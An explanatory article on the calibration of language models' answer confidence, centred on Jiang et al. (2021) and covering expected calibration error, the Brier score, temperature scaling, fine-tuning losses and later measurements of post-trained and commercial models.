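# Jiang et al. (2021) on the calibration of language models for question answering

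## Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. When people use the model to answer questions, the probability of an answer can serve as a measure of confidence in it. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are right, and a user can use the confidence to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first.

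Zhengbao Jiang and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University and Jun Araki and Haibo Ding of Bosch Research studied this property in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021). They found that the probabilities of three models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, did not match the chance that an answer was right, and they tried several ways to correct them. The mismatch concerned them because a wrong answer in healthcare or finance can do serious harm.

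Three of the four researchers had already worked with Frank Xu on a related question, how much factual knowledge a model holds. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2020), they noted that a model may fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a _". A test with a single wording therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's knowledge. By finding wordings automatically, Jiang, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy on LAMA, a benchmark of simple facts, from 31.1% to 39.6%. About six answers in ten were still wrong, and a user had no way to tell which ones.

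### From token probabilities to a confidence

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

$$P_{LM}(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{|Y|} P_{LM}(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

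The raw product is a poor measure of confidence because the model spreads its probability over every string it could write, including other wordings of the same answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare an answer only with a list of candidate answers. In a multiple-choice question, the candidates are the printed options. The model receives the question with all the options and their letters, and Jiang and colleagues score each option by its text rather than its letter.

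In extractive question answering, the answer is a span of text in a passage, and a passage has too many spans to score them all. The method therefore keeps only the ten tokens in the passage to which the model assigns the highest probability of being the first token of an answer. It then scores the spans of up to about twenty tokens that begin at those tokens, and keeps the five most probable as candidates. Jiang and colleagues left out questions with free-form answers, which they found hard to grade because a paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct.

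The confidence of an answer is its probability divided by the sum over all the candidates, a set written $\mathcal{I}(X)$:

$$P_N(\hat{Y} \mid X) = \frac{P_{LM}(\hat{Y} \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} P_{LM}(Y' \mid X)}$$

The model returns the candidate with the highest probability, $\hat{Y}$. Dividing by the candidates' total probability makes their confidences add up to 1, so each confidence is relative to the list. Suppose that four options have raw probabilities of 0.0097, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0001. When generating freely, the model would write one of these four answers about once in a hundred attempts, yet the first option gets a confidence of 0.97. Likewise, the confidences of five candidate spans add up to 1 even if the right span is not among them.

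One of the two examples in the 2021 paper is a school science question: "Oxygen and sugar are the products of", with the options cell division, digestion, photosynthesis and respiration. The right answer is photosynthesis, but the model gave respiration a confidence of 1.00 and the other three 0.00. After further training, one of the paper's methods for improving calibration, the model gave photosynthesis 0.83 and respiration 0.14. In the other example, which is extractive, the model gave 0.91 to a wrong span, "public official".

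### Perfect calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

A single wrong answer cannot show that a model is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers to which it gives 0.9. (At 1.00, which after rounding means at least 0.995, errors ought to be very rare, so the photosynthesis question is at least a bad sign.) Calibration is a property of many answers together, and perfect calibration is the condition

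$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid P_N(\hat{Y} \mid X) = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $Y$ is now the true answer. The definition follows Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and document classifiers, who also give it in plain numbers: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right.

No finite test can check this condition directly, since hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence. The usual solution is to sort answers by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width. With ten bins, for example, one bin holds answers with confidence above 0.9, the next holds those above 0.8 and up to 0.9, and so on. For each bin $B_m$, one computes the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$.

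A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, usually with one bar for each bin. If calibration is perfect, the bars end on the diagonal. Bars that stop below it indicate overconfidence, meaning that confidence is higher than accuracy. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and weights each gap by the size of its bin:

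$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers in all the bins, and a perfect score is zero. Jiang et al. credit the measure to Guo et al., who took it from Naeini et al. (2015).

Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out, a weakness of binning that Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have a confidence of 0.92 and are all correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are correct 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero, even though the model is underconfident in the first half, overconfident in the second, and more confident in the less accurate half.

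### All candidates, or only the chosen answer

The ECE formula does not specify which answers go into the bins. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues include every candidate answer, each with its own confidence, and count a candidate as right if it is the true answer. A four-option question thus contributes four entries, three of them necessarily wrong. The condition for perfect calibration above, by contrast, concerns only the answer that the model returns.

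The choice changes the numbers substantially. For example, a model might answer 100 four-option questions, always giving a probability of 0.97 to its chosen answer and 0.01 to each of the other three, and get 70 right.

Over the chosen answers there is one occupied bin. Confidence is 0.97, accuracy is 0.70, and ECE is 0.27.

Over all candidates there are 400 entries in two bins. The 100 chosen answers make up a quarter of the entries and have the same gap of 0.27. The other 300 have a confidence of 0.01. On each of the 30 questions that the model got wrong, the true answer is among them, so 30 of the 300 are right. That is an accuracy of 0.10 and a gap of 0.09. Together:

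$$\text{ECE} = 0.25 \times 0.27 + 0.75 \times 0.09 = 0.135$$

The error has halved, although the model and its answers are the same. This happens because confidences add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, so if the confidence in the chosen answer is too high, the confidences in the other options are too low by the same total amount. If a model treats its unchosen options alike, as this one does, a gap of $g$ on the chosen answer becomes $2g/K$ over all candidates, where $K$ is the number of options. With two options the two figures are equal, and with five a gap of 0.27 would become 0.108. Conversely, an ECE of 0.2 over all candidates of four-option questions would mean a gap of 0.4 on the answers that the model returns.

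Later work has measured calibration using either all the answer options or only the top one, sometimes doing both in one paper. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) draw their calibration charts from all the options but compute ECE from the top option only, because that seemed to them to be the convention. They note that this makes the ECE larger, as it does in the example. The calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) use the confidence in each of the options A to D. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) uses only the selected answer. In a typical reading from its plot, answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time.

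MosaicML's software metric *InContextLearningMCExpectedCalibrationError* cites the 2021 paper as its source but measures calibration differently. It uses only the top choice, and it averages the token probabilities where Jiang and colleagues multiply them, which changes the confidence values.

Nixon and colleagues argue for looking at every prediction, since a physician may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease. They also warn that very small probabilities can dilute the score when there are many wrong classes. This happens mildly in the example, where three quarters of the weight is on options that the model had nearly ruled out. ECE over chosen answers is more useful to someone who sees only the returned answer and wants to know whether to trust it. An ECE from the 2021 paper is not directly comparable to an ECE over top choices.

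### What ECE misses, and the Brier score

A second model might give 0.25 to every option of every question. All 400 candidates would then fall into one bin with a confidence of 0.25, and exactly 100 of them would be right. The model's ECE would be 0, a perfect score, even though its confidences contain no information about the questions.

Expected calibration error vanishes when all the confidences land in one bin at the base rate, the overall share of right answers. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse". According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a constant forecast at the sample's base rate does at least as well on existing calibration measures as a forecast of the true probabilities.

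An estimator can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still have a worse ECE than a constant estimate. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) gives an example in which half of a model's answers are right, and an estimator assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.25, while assigning 0.5 to every answer gives an ECE of 0.

The Brier score does not reward the constant in this way. It goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

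$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If the true chance of being right is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the Brier score over ECE for this reason.

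Averaging the same expression over the bins of each of the two example models splits the model's Brier score into a part for miscalibration and a part for remaining uncertainty. Over all candidates, the overconfident model scores about 0.144, with 0.024 from miscalibration and 0.120 from remaining uncertainty. The uniform model scores 0.1875, all of it from remaining uncertainty. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score ranks the overconfident model above the uniform one, the reverse of the ranking by ECE.

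This ranking also depends on what one counts. The uniform model's figures for chosen answers assume that it picks at random and gets 25 of the 100 questions right.

| | ECE, chosen answers | ECE, all candidates | Brier, chosen answers | Brier, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on its choice, right on 70 of 100 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.283 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 on every option | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

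The uniform model also has the better Brier score when only chosen answers are scored. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores the probability that a model states for its one answer, lists 0.1875 as the baseline for random guessing on four-option questions. The overconfident model would do worse than this baseline despite being right on 70 questions in 100, because a score over chosen answers measures only how well the confidence fits the choice and doesn't directly reward choosing well. A constant confidence of 0.70 would have fitted these choices better, with a score of 0.21.

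Jiang and colleagues report accuracy alongside ECE and do not use the Brier score. Accuracy is enough to detect the uniform model, which gets a quarter of the questions right, but not a model that is right on the same 70 questions and always gives 0.70 to the option it chooses and 0.10 to each of the others. That model has an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 0 by either convention, but its confidence is the same on the 30 wrong answers as on the 70 right ones. A lower ECE therefore does not necessarily make wrong answers easier to identify.

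## Whether language models' answer probabilities are calibrated

Jiang and colleagues answered this question with "a relatively emphatic no". Their main model was T5, the largest language model then publicly available, which learned from web text by filling in missing words. Its largest version has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but most of the experiments used the 3-billion version to save computation. Because filling in missing words prepares a model poorly for answering questions, they also tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets in one text format. For comparison, they gave the same further training to two smaller models, BART (0.4 billion parameters) and GPT-2 large (0.7 billion).

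The questions came from eleven multiple-choice datasets and five extractive ones. Jiang and colleagues fitted their corrections on some of these datasets and tested them on others, so each correction had to work on questions from a new source. Most of the multiple-choice data for fitting consisted of science and common-sense questions. The test sets included questions about stories (MCTest), social situations (SIQA) and English exams (RACE). MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was a separate, harder test. Jiang and colleagues left out free-form answers, so the result covers only questions with a list of candidate answers.

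The table gives the results before any correction. Accuracy and ECE are averages over the datasets in each group, and ECE is calculated over all the candidate answers.

| Model | Multiple choice: accuracy | ECE | MMLU: accuracy | ECE | Extractive: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3B | 31.3% | 0.231 | 26.8% | 0.248 | 19.1% | 0.166 |
| T5, 11B | 35.9% | 0.206 | 27.4% | 0.235 | – | – |
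| UnifiedQA, 3B | 76.9% | 0.095 | 43.7% | 0.222 | 40.1% | 0.114 |
| UnifiedQA, 11B | 81.6% | 0.067 | 47.9% | 0.175 | – | – |
| BART | 29.5% | 0.225 | – | – | – | – |
| BART, UnifiedQA training | 66.2% | 0.166 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 27.2% | 0.244 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 large, UnifiedQA training | 41.4% | 0.243 | – | – | – | – |

The models without question-answering training could barely do the task. T5-3B answered 27% of MMLU questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. These models' high ECE shows that they were overconfident, but their answers were too inaccurate to rely on anyway.

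UnifiedQA's ECE of 0.222 understates its overconfidence in the answers it chose, because the figure covers all four options. If the model treats its unchosen options alike, its confidence in the chosen answer exceeded its accuracy by about 44 percentage points. Its accuracy was 44%, so its average confidence would have been about 88%. This fits the paper's histograms for the multiple-choice test sets, in which most confidences lie close to 0 or 1.

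The larger versions of T5 and UnifiedQA were better calibrated than the smaller ones. Higher accuracy explains only part of this. With four options, a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of half its error rate. That would be 0.28 at UnifiedQA-3B's accuracy on MMLU and 0.26 at the 11B version's. Their actual ECEs were 79% and 67% of these values. In contrast, Guo and colleagues had found that a large modern image classifier was worse calibrated than a small old one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models differ because they are trained on far more data, but they did not test this. Two sizes of one model are also weak evidence for a trend.

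### Base models scored by letter

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic cited the 2021 paper among those that had found it necessary to adjust a model's predictions. They tested four base models, trained only to predict text, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The prompt labeled each answer option with a letter, and they took the probability the model gave that letter as its confidence in the option. Without any adjustment, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

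Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, so easy questions alone do not explain the good calibration.

Calibration was poorer with BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its answer in full, than with lettered options. The default format is the closest thing to a test of the 2021 method, which also scores the text of each option. Scoring a letter, which is a single token, avoids the effect of an answer's length on its probability.

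Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also harmed calibration, which was good when all the options were concrete answers. The 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, even after seeing examples.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4 before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. For GPT-4 this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. On a subset of MMLU, ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. GPT-4 did not become worse at answering, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried.

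The post-trained GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is only a third of UnifiedQA-3B's, but GPT-4 made far fewer errors. The base model answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly. At that accuracy, a model certain of every answer would have an ECE of about 0.07 over all options. If OpenAI's ECE counts every option, as its plots do, the post-trained model may have been about as overconfident as a model with that accuracy can be. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's report does not give the accuracy on the MMLU subset used to measure calibration.

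OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method, and outsiders could not examine what had caused the change. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, studied six models whose developers had released both the base and post-trained versions. Post-trained models normally use a chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. To separate the effect of this format from that of post-training, the researchers had each post-trained model answer MMLU questions twice, once with the plain prompt given to the base model and once in the chat format. They again measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to an answer letter.

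| ECE on MMLU | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with post-training, then to 0.220 with the chat format. Most of the loss of calibration therefore came with post-training. Accuracy rose slightly at both steps.

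These figures are probably for chosen answers only, so comparing them with those of 2021 takes some care. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they count all four options, as Jiang and colleagues do, but some of their results are inconsistent with this. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was right on 58% of the questions and had a Brier score of 0.416. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so a wrongly answered question can contribute at most 0.5 to a Brier score over all options, and a correctly answered one at most 0.25. At 58% accuracy, the score could not exceed 0.36. If only chosen answers are counted, a model with this accuracy that was always certain would have a Brier score and an ECE of about 0.42, almost exactly what the paper reports.

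The corresponding figures for UnifiedQA would then be the estimated gaps on its chosen answers, about 0.44 for the 3B version and 0.35 for the 11B. The base models are much better calibrated than UnifiedQA whether the figures cover only chosen answers or all options. If they cover only chosen answers, all the chat models except Gemma 3 4B were also better calibrated than UnifiedQA, but if they covered all options, three of the six would have been worse calibrated than UnifiedQA-3B.

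Like the models of 2021, post-trained models often assign full confidence to an answer. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

The later studies differ from the 2021 paper in the models, prompts, scoring and bins. Jiang and colleagues used bins of equal width but did not state how many. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width. The choice of bins can change an ECE somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between an ECE of 0.04 and one of 0.2.

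Scoring the answer's letter instead of its full text is a better candidate explanation for the gap, since Kadavath and colleagues saw its effect within their own models. But nobody in these studies scored UnifiedQA by letter or tested a recent base model with the 2021 procedure, so it is still unknown how much of the gap comes from the scoring and how much from the models.

Model size seems to matter less for calibration than the 2021 results suggested. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that even base models of a billion parameters or fewer are well calibrated. It measures calibration differently, though, grouping a model's possible answers by meaning and checking whether the probability of each meaning is right.

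The same paper compares three versions of Mistral 7B to find out which kind of post-training harms calibration. The base model and a version post-trained only on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) were both fairly well calibrated. A third version was also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to train a model to favor the one people preferred, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the GPT-4 result but makes UnifiedQA's severe overconfidence harder to explain, because UnifiedQA was fine-tuned only on correct answers, with no preference training.

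### A model's confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format made calibration worse in all six models they tested, and they tested whether this was because of who appeared to be speaking. They showed each model an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They put the answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message.

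They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, a percentage that the model wrote, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". When the answer was in the assistant's message, average confidence was higher by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively, and ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. Confidence was higher for both right and wrong answers.

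Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's message. The models were therefore overconfident in the answers they were shown, and more so when the answers were presented as their own.

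Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They also found it in mathematics problems, in questions without listed options, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the differences on MMLU were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. They interpret the bias as a model treating its having given an answer as evidence for that answer.

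The experiment does not fully isolate this effect. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers placed each option in the model's message in turn, so the model had not really chosen the answers. The request for a percentage also referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and some of the effect may come from this wording. The practical advice for users is still to present the answer as someone else's before asking how likely it is to be right.

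### The confidence that commercial models state

Developers have published little about calibration since GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* covers nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which gives a calibration figure. Many commercial services also restrict access to token probabilities, so researchers often rely on stated confidence, a number the model writes in its reply.

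Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025: nine from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and two versions of Llama 3.1. They preregistered their analysis plan. On most of the six question sets, the model reasoned briefly, answered, and stated a probability. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

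This average combines large overconfidence on some questions with large underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, but its stated confidence was 86%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, was right on 97% of the same puzzles, with a stated confidence of 82%. Only 86 puzzles remained after exclusions, so these percentages are uncertain. On SAT reading questions, o3 was right 98% of the time, with a stated confidence of 76%. A harder mix of questions would have produced more overconfidence on average, and an easier mix would have produced less.

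Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts when they will die, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. Models gave an average probability of 34% for a margin of 1 year, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when the true figure was 92%. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

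The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Part of this advantage may come from memory. When Michael and colleagues had another model check the replies, it found strong evidence of specific life-table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another question set, HaluEval, relates to the experiments on ownership because the prompt described ready-made answers as the model's own. The model had to rate its confidence in them. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, although only 52% of the answers were right. The average for o3 was 54%, so the prompt did not mislead every model.

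*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer commercial models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, asking each question three times. A quarter of the questions were about spatial situations, a quarter were calculations, a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books, and the rest concerned facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each time, the model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100.

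For comparison, the last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its own overall accuracy, such as 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, as its probability on every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
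| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored far better than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence, so its stated confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than a constant confidence would have, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored considerably worse. Flash-Lite is the newer of the two Gemini models, so a later release date does not guarantee better calibration. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse at the high one, at 0.121.

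The ranking is based on 200 questions by a single author and on one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Small differences in it therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to dismiss. Some errors were also due to underconfidence rather than overconfidence, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that high-performing models tended to state 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right, but were right far more often.

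## Fine-tuning the model and rescaling its confidence

UnifiedQA had learned to answer questions by raising the probability of each correct answer's text. This training never compared the correct answer with the other candidates, although the confidence depends on exactly that comparison. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained the model further with two losses that do compare them. (A loss is the quantity that training reduces.)

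The softmax loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the right answer $Y$:

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log P_N(Y \mid X)$$

The loss is 0.11 when the confidence in the right answer is 0.9 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. For the photosynthesis question, where that confidence rounded to 0.00, the loss is at least 5.3. The loss is zero only when the confidence is 1.

The margin loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{Y' \neq Y} \max(0,\; \delta + s(Y') - s(Y))$$

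where each candidate's score $s$ is the logarithm of its probability, and $\delta$ is a gap fixed in advance. A wrong candidate adds nothing to the loss once its score is at least $\delta$ below that of the right answer. With a gap of 2, for example, the right answer must be about 7.4 times as probable as each wrong one. If three wrong candidates trail by exactly that much, the confidence in the right answer is only 0.71, but the margin loss is already zero. The softmax loss would continue to favor a higher confidence.

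Jiang and colleagues tried the margin loss because support vector machines, an older kind of classifier trained with a similar margin, give fairly good probabilities after rescaling. The loss's formula does not make confidence equal the chance of being right, so the evidence that it works comes only from experiments.

The table gives the ECE over all candidates on datasets that the further training did not use. The last two rows show results for the model trained with the margin loss after applying corrections explained below.

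| ECE | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, MMLU | 11B, multiple choice | 11B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.175 |
| Softmax loss | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.041 | 0.129 |
| Margin loss | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Margin loss, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Margin loss, decision trees | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.108 |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in every case. The margin loss did better than the softmax loss throughout, and also for BART and GPT-2. This may be because it stops raising confidence on questions the model already answers correctly by a clear margin, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

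The two losses hardly helped on extractive questions, lowering ECE from 0.114 to 0.110 with the softmax loss and 0.112 with the margin loss. Jiang and colleagues suggest that spans the model picks out are harder to calibrate than answer options written by people. The confidences were also spread more evenly across candidates to begin with, with an average entropy of 0.40, compared with 0.13 for multiple choice.

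### Temperature scaling and decision trees

Temperature scaling leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its confidences afterwards. It divides every candidate's log-probability by one number, the temperature $T$, which is the same as raising the probability to the power $1/T$:

$$P_T(\hat{Y} \mid X) = \frac{P_{LM}(\hat{Y} \mid X)^{1/T}}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}(X)} P_{LM}(Y' \mid X)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the confidences closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The order of the candidates never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Many chat services offer a temperature setting that applies the same arithmetic to the next token, but they use it to make the text more or less varied. For calibration, researchers fit the temperature to questions with known answers. Jiang and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest softmax loss on held-out questions from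 their training datasets.

The benefit was largest on MMLU, where ECE fell from 0.144 to 0.075 for the 3B model. On the other multiple-choice test sets it fell only from 0.057 to 0.049, and for the 11B model it rose slightly.

A temperature that suits one set of questions can be too high for another. Jiang and colleagues found this when they combined temperature scaling with their other methods. The temperature fitted on the training datasets was 1.35, which made the overconfident model underconfident. When they instead fitted the temperature on the test datasets, which isn't possible in practice, they got 1.13 and almost perfect calibration. If a model splits its confidence 0.90 to 0.10 between two candidates, a temperature of 1.35 changes the split to about 0.84 to 0.16, and 1.13 to about 0.87 to 0.13. The original UnifiedQA was less well calibrated on the training datasets than on the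 test datasets, with an ECE of 0.133 against 0.095, which probably explains why the temperature fitted on the training datasets was higher.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct each confidence using more information. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees of yes-or-no tests in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the raw confidence, the entropy of the confidences over the candidates, the lengths of the question and answer, and the model's perplexity on the question, which is high when the text is unlike what the model learned from. The trees gave the best result of any method on extractive questions, but only lowered ECE from 0.114 to 0.103. On multiple choice, they nearly doubled the 11B model's ECE, from 0.034 to 0.065, so the extra features did not make the correction more reliable than using a single temperature.

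### Calibration without discrimination

Si, Min and colleagues (2022) objected in *Re-Examining Calibration* that temperature scaling can achieve a low ECE without helping users recognize wrong answers. They tested a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.271 to 0.040 but reduced MacroCE only from 0.436 to 0.425. MacroCE is the equally weighted average of how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers and how far it exceeds 0 on wrong ones.

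If $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidences in right and wrong answers, the measure simplifies to

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1 - (\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}})}{2}$$

Confidence was 13 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones before scaling, and 15 points higher after it. In another comparison, giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out questions, produced the lowest ECE. On Natural Questions, this method had an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling.

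The objection is correct, but it concerns discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, not calibration. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless confidence and 1 for a perfect one. Temperature scaling fits a single number, which corrects the scale of the model's confidence but adds no information about which answers are wrong. With two candidates per question, it preserves the order of the answers' confidences, so it cannot change AUROC. With more candidates, the order can change somewhat.

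MacroCE favors extreme values, so it is not a pure measure of discrimination either. A model that gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its MacroCE is 0.4. Replacing these values with 1 and 0 would lower its MacroCE to 0 without improving the separation. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate confidence values to express real uncertainty.

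In a user study by Si and colleagues, the rescaled confidence helped somewhat. Twenty people judged whether 100 answers were right, with five people in each of four conditions. Their F1 score, which rewards accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, was 0.46 when they saw no confidence score, 0.48 with the raw confidence and 0.54 with the rescaled confidence. It was 0.58 with a method the researchers had designed to lower MacroCE. That method gives a confidence of 1 if enough versions of the model saved during training agree on the answer, and 0 otherwise. With so few people in each condition, the differences are only suggestive.

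### One temperature for an assistant

Users may ask a general assistant about anything, so a temperature is most useful if it works across subjects. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant models, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. This strong correction changes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.71 and 0.29. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

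Later results are less encouraging. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models trained on human preferences. They fitted each model's temperature twice, once on multiple-choice questions like those in the test and once on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. The table shows the ECE over chosen answers.

| ECE | No scaling | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
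|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

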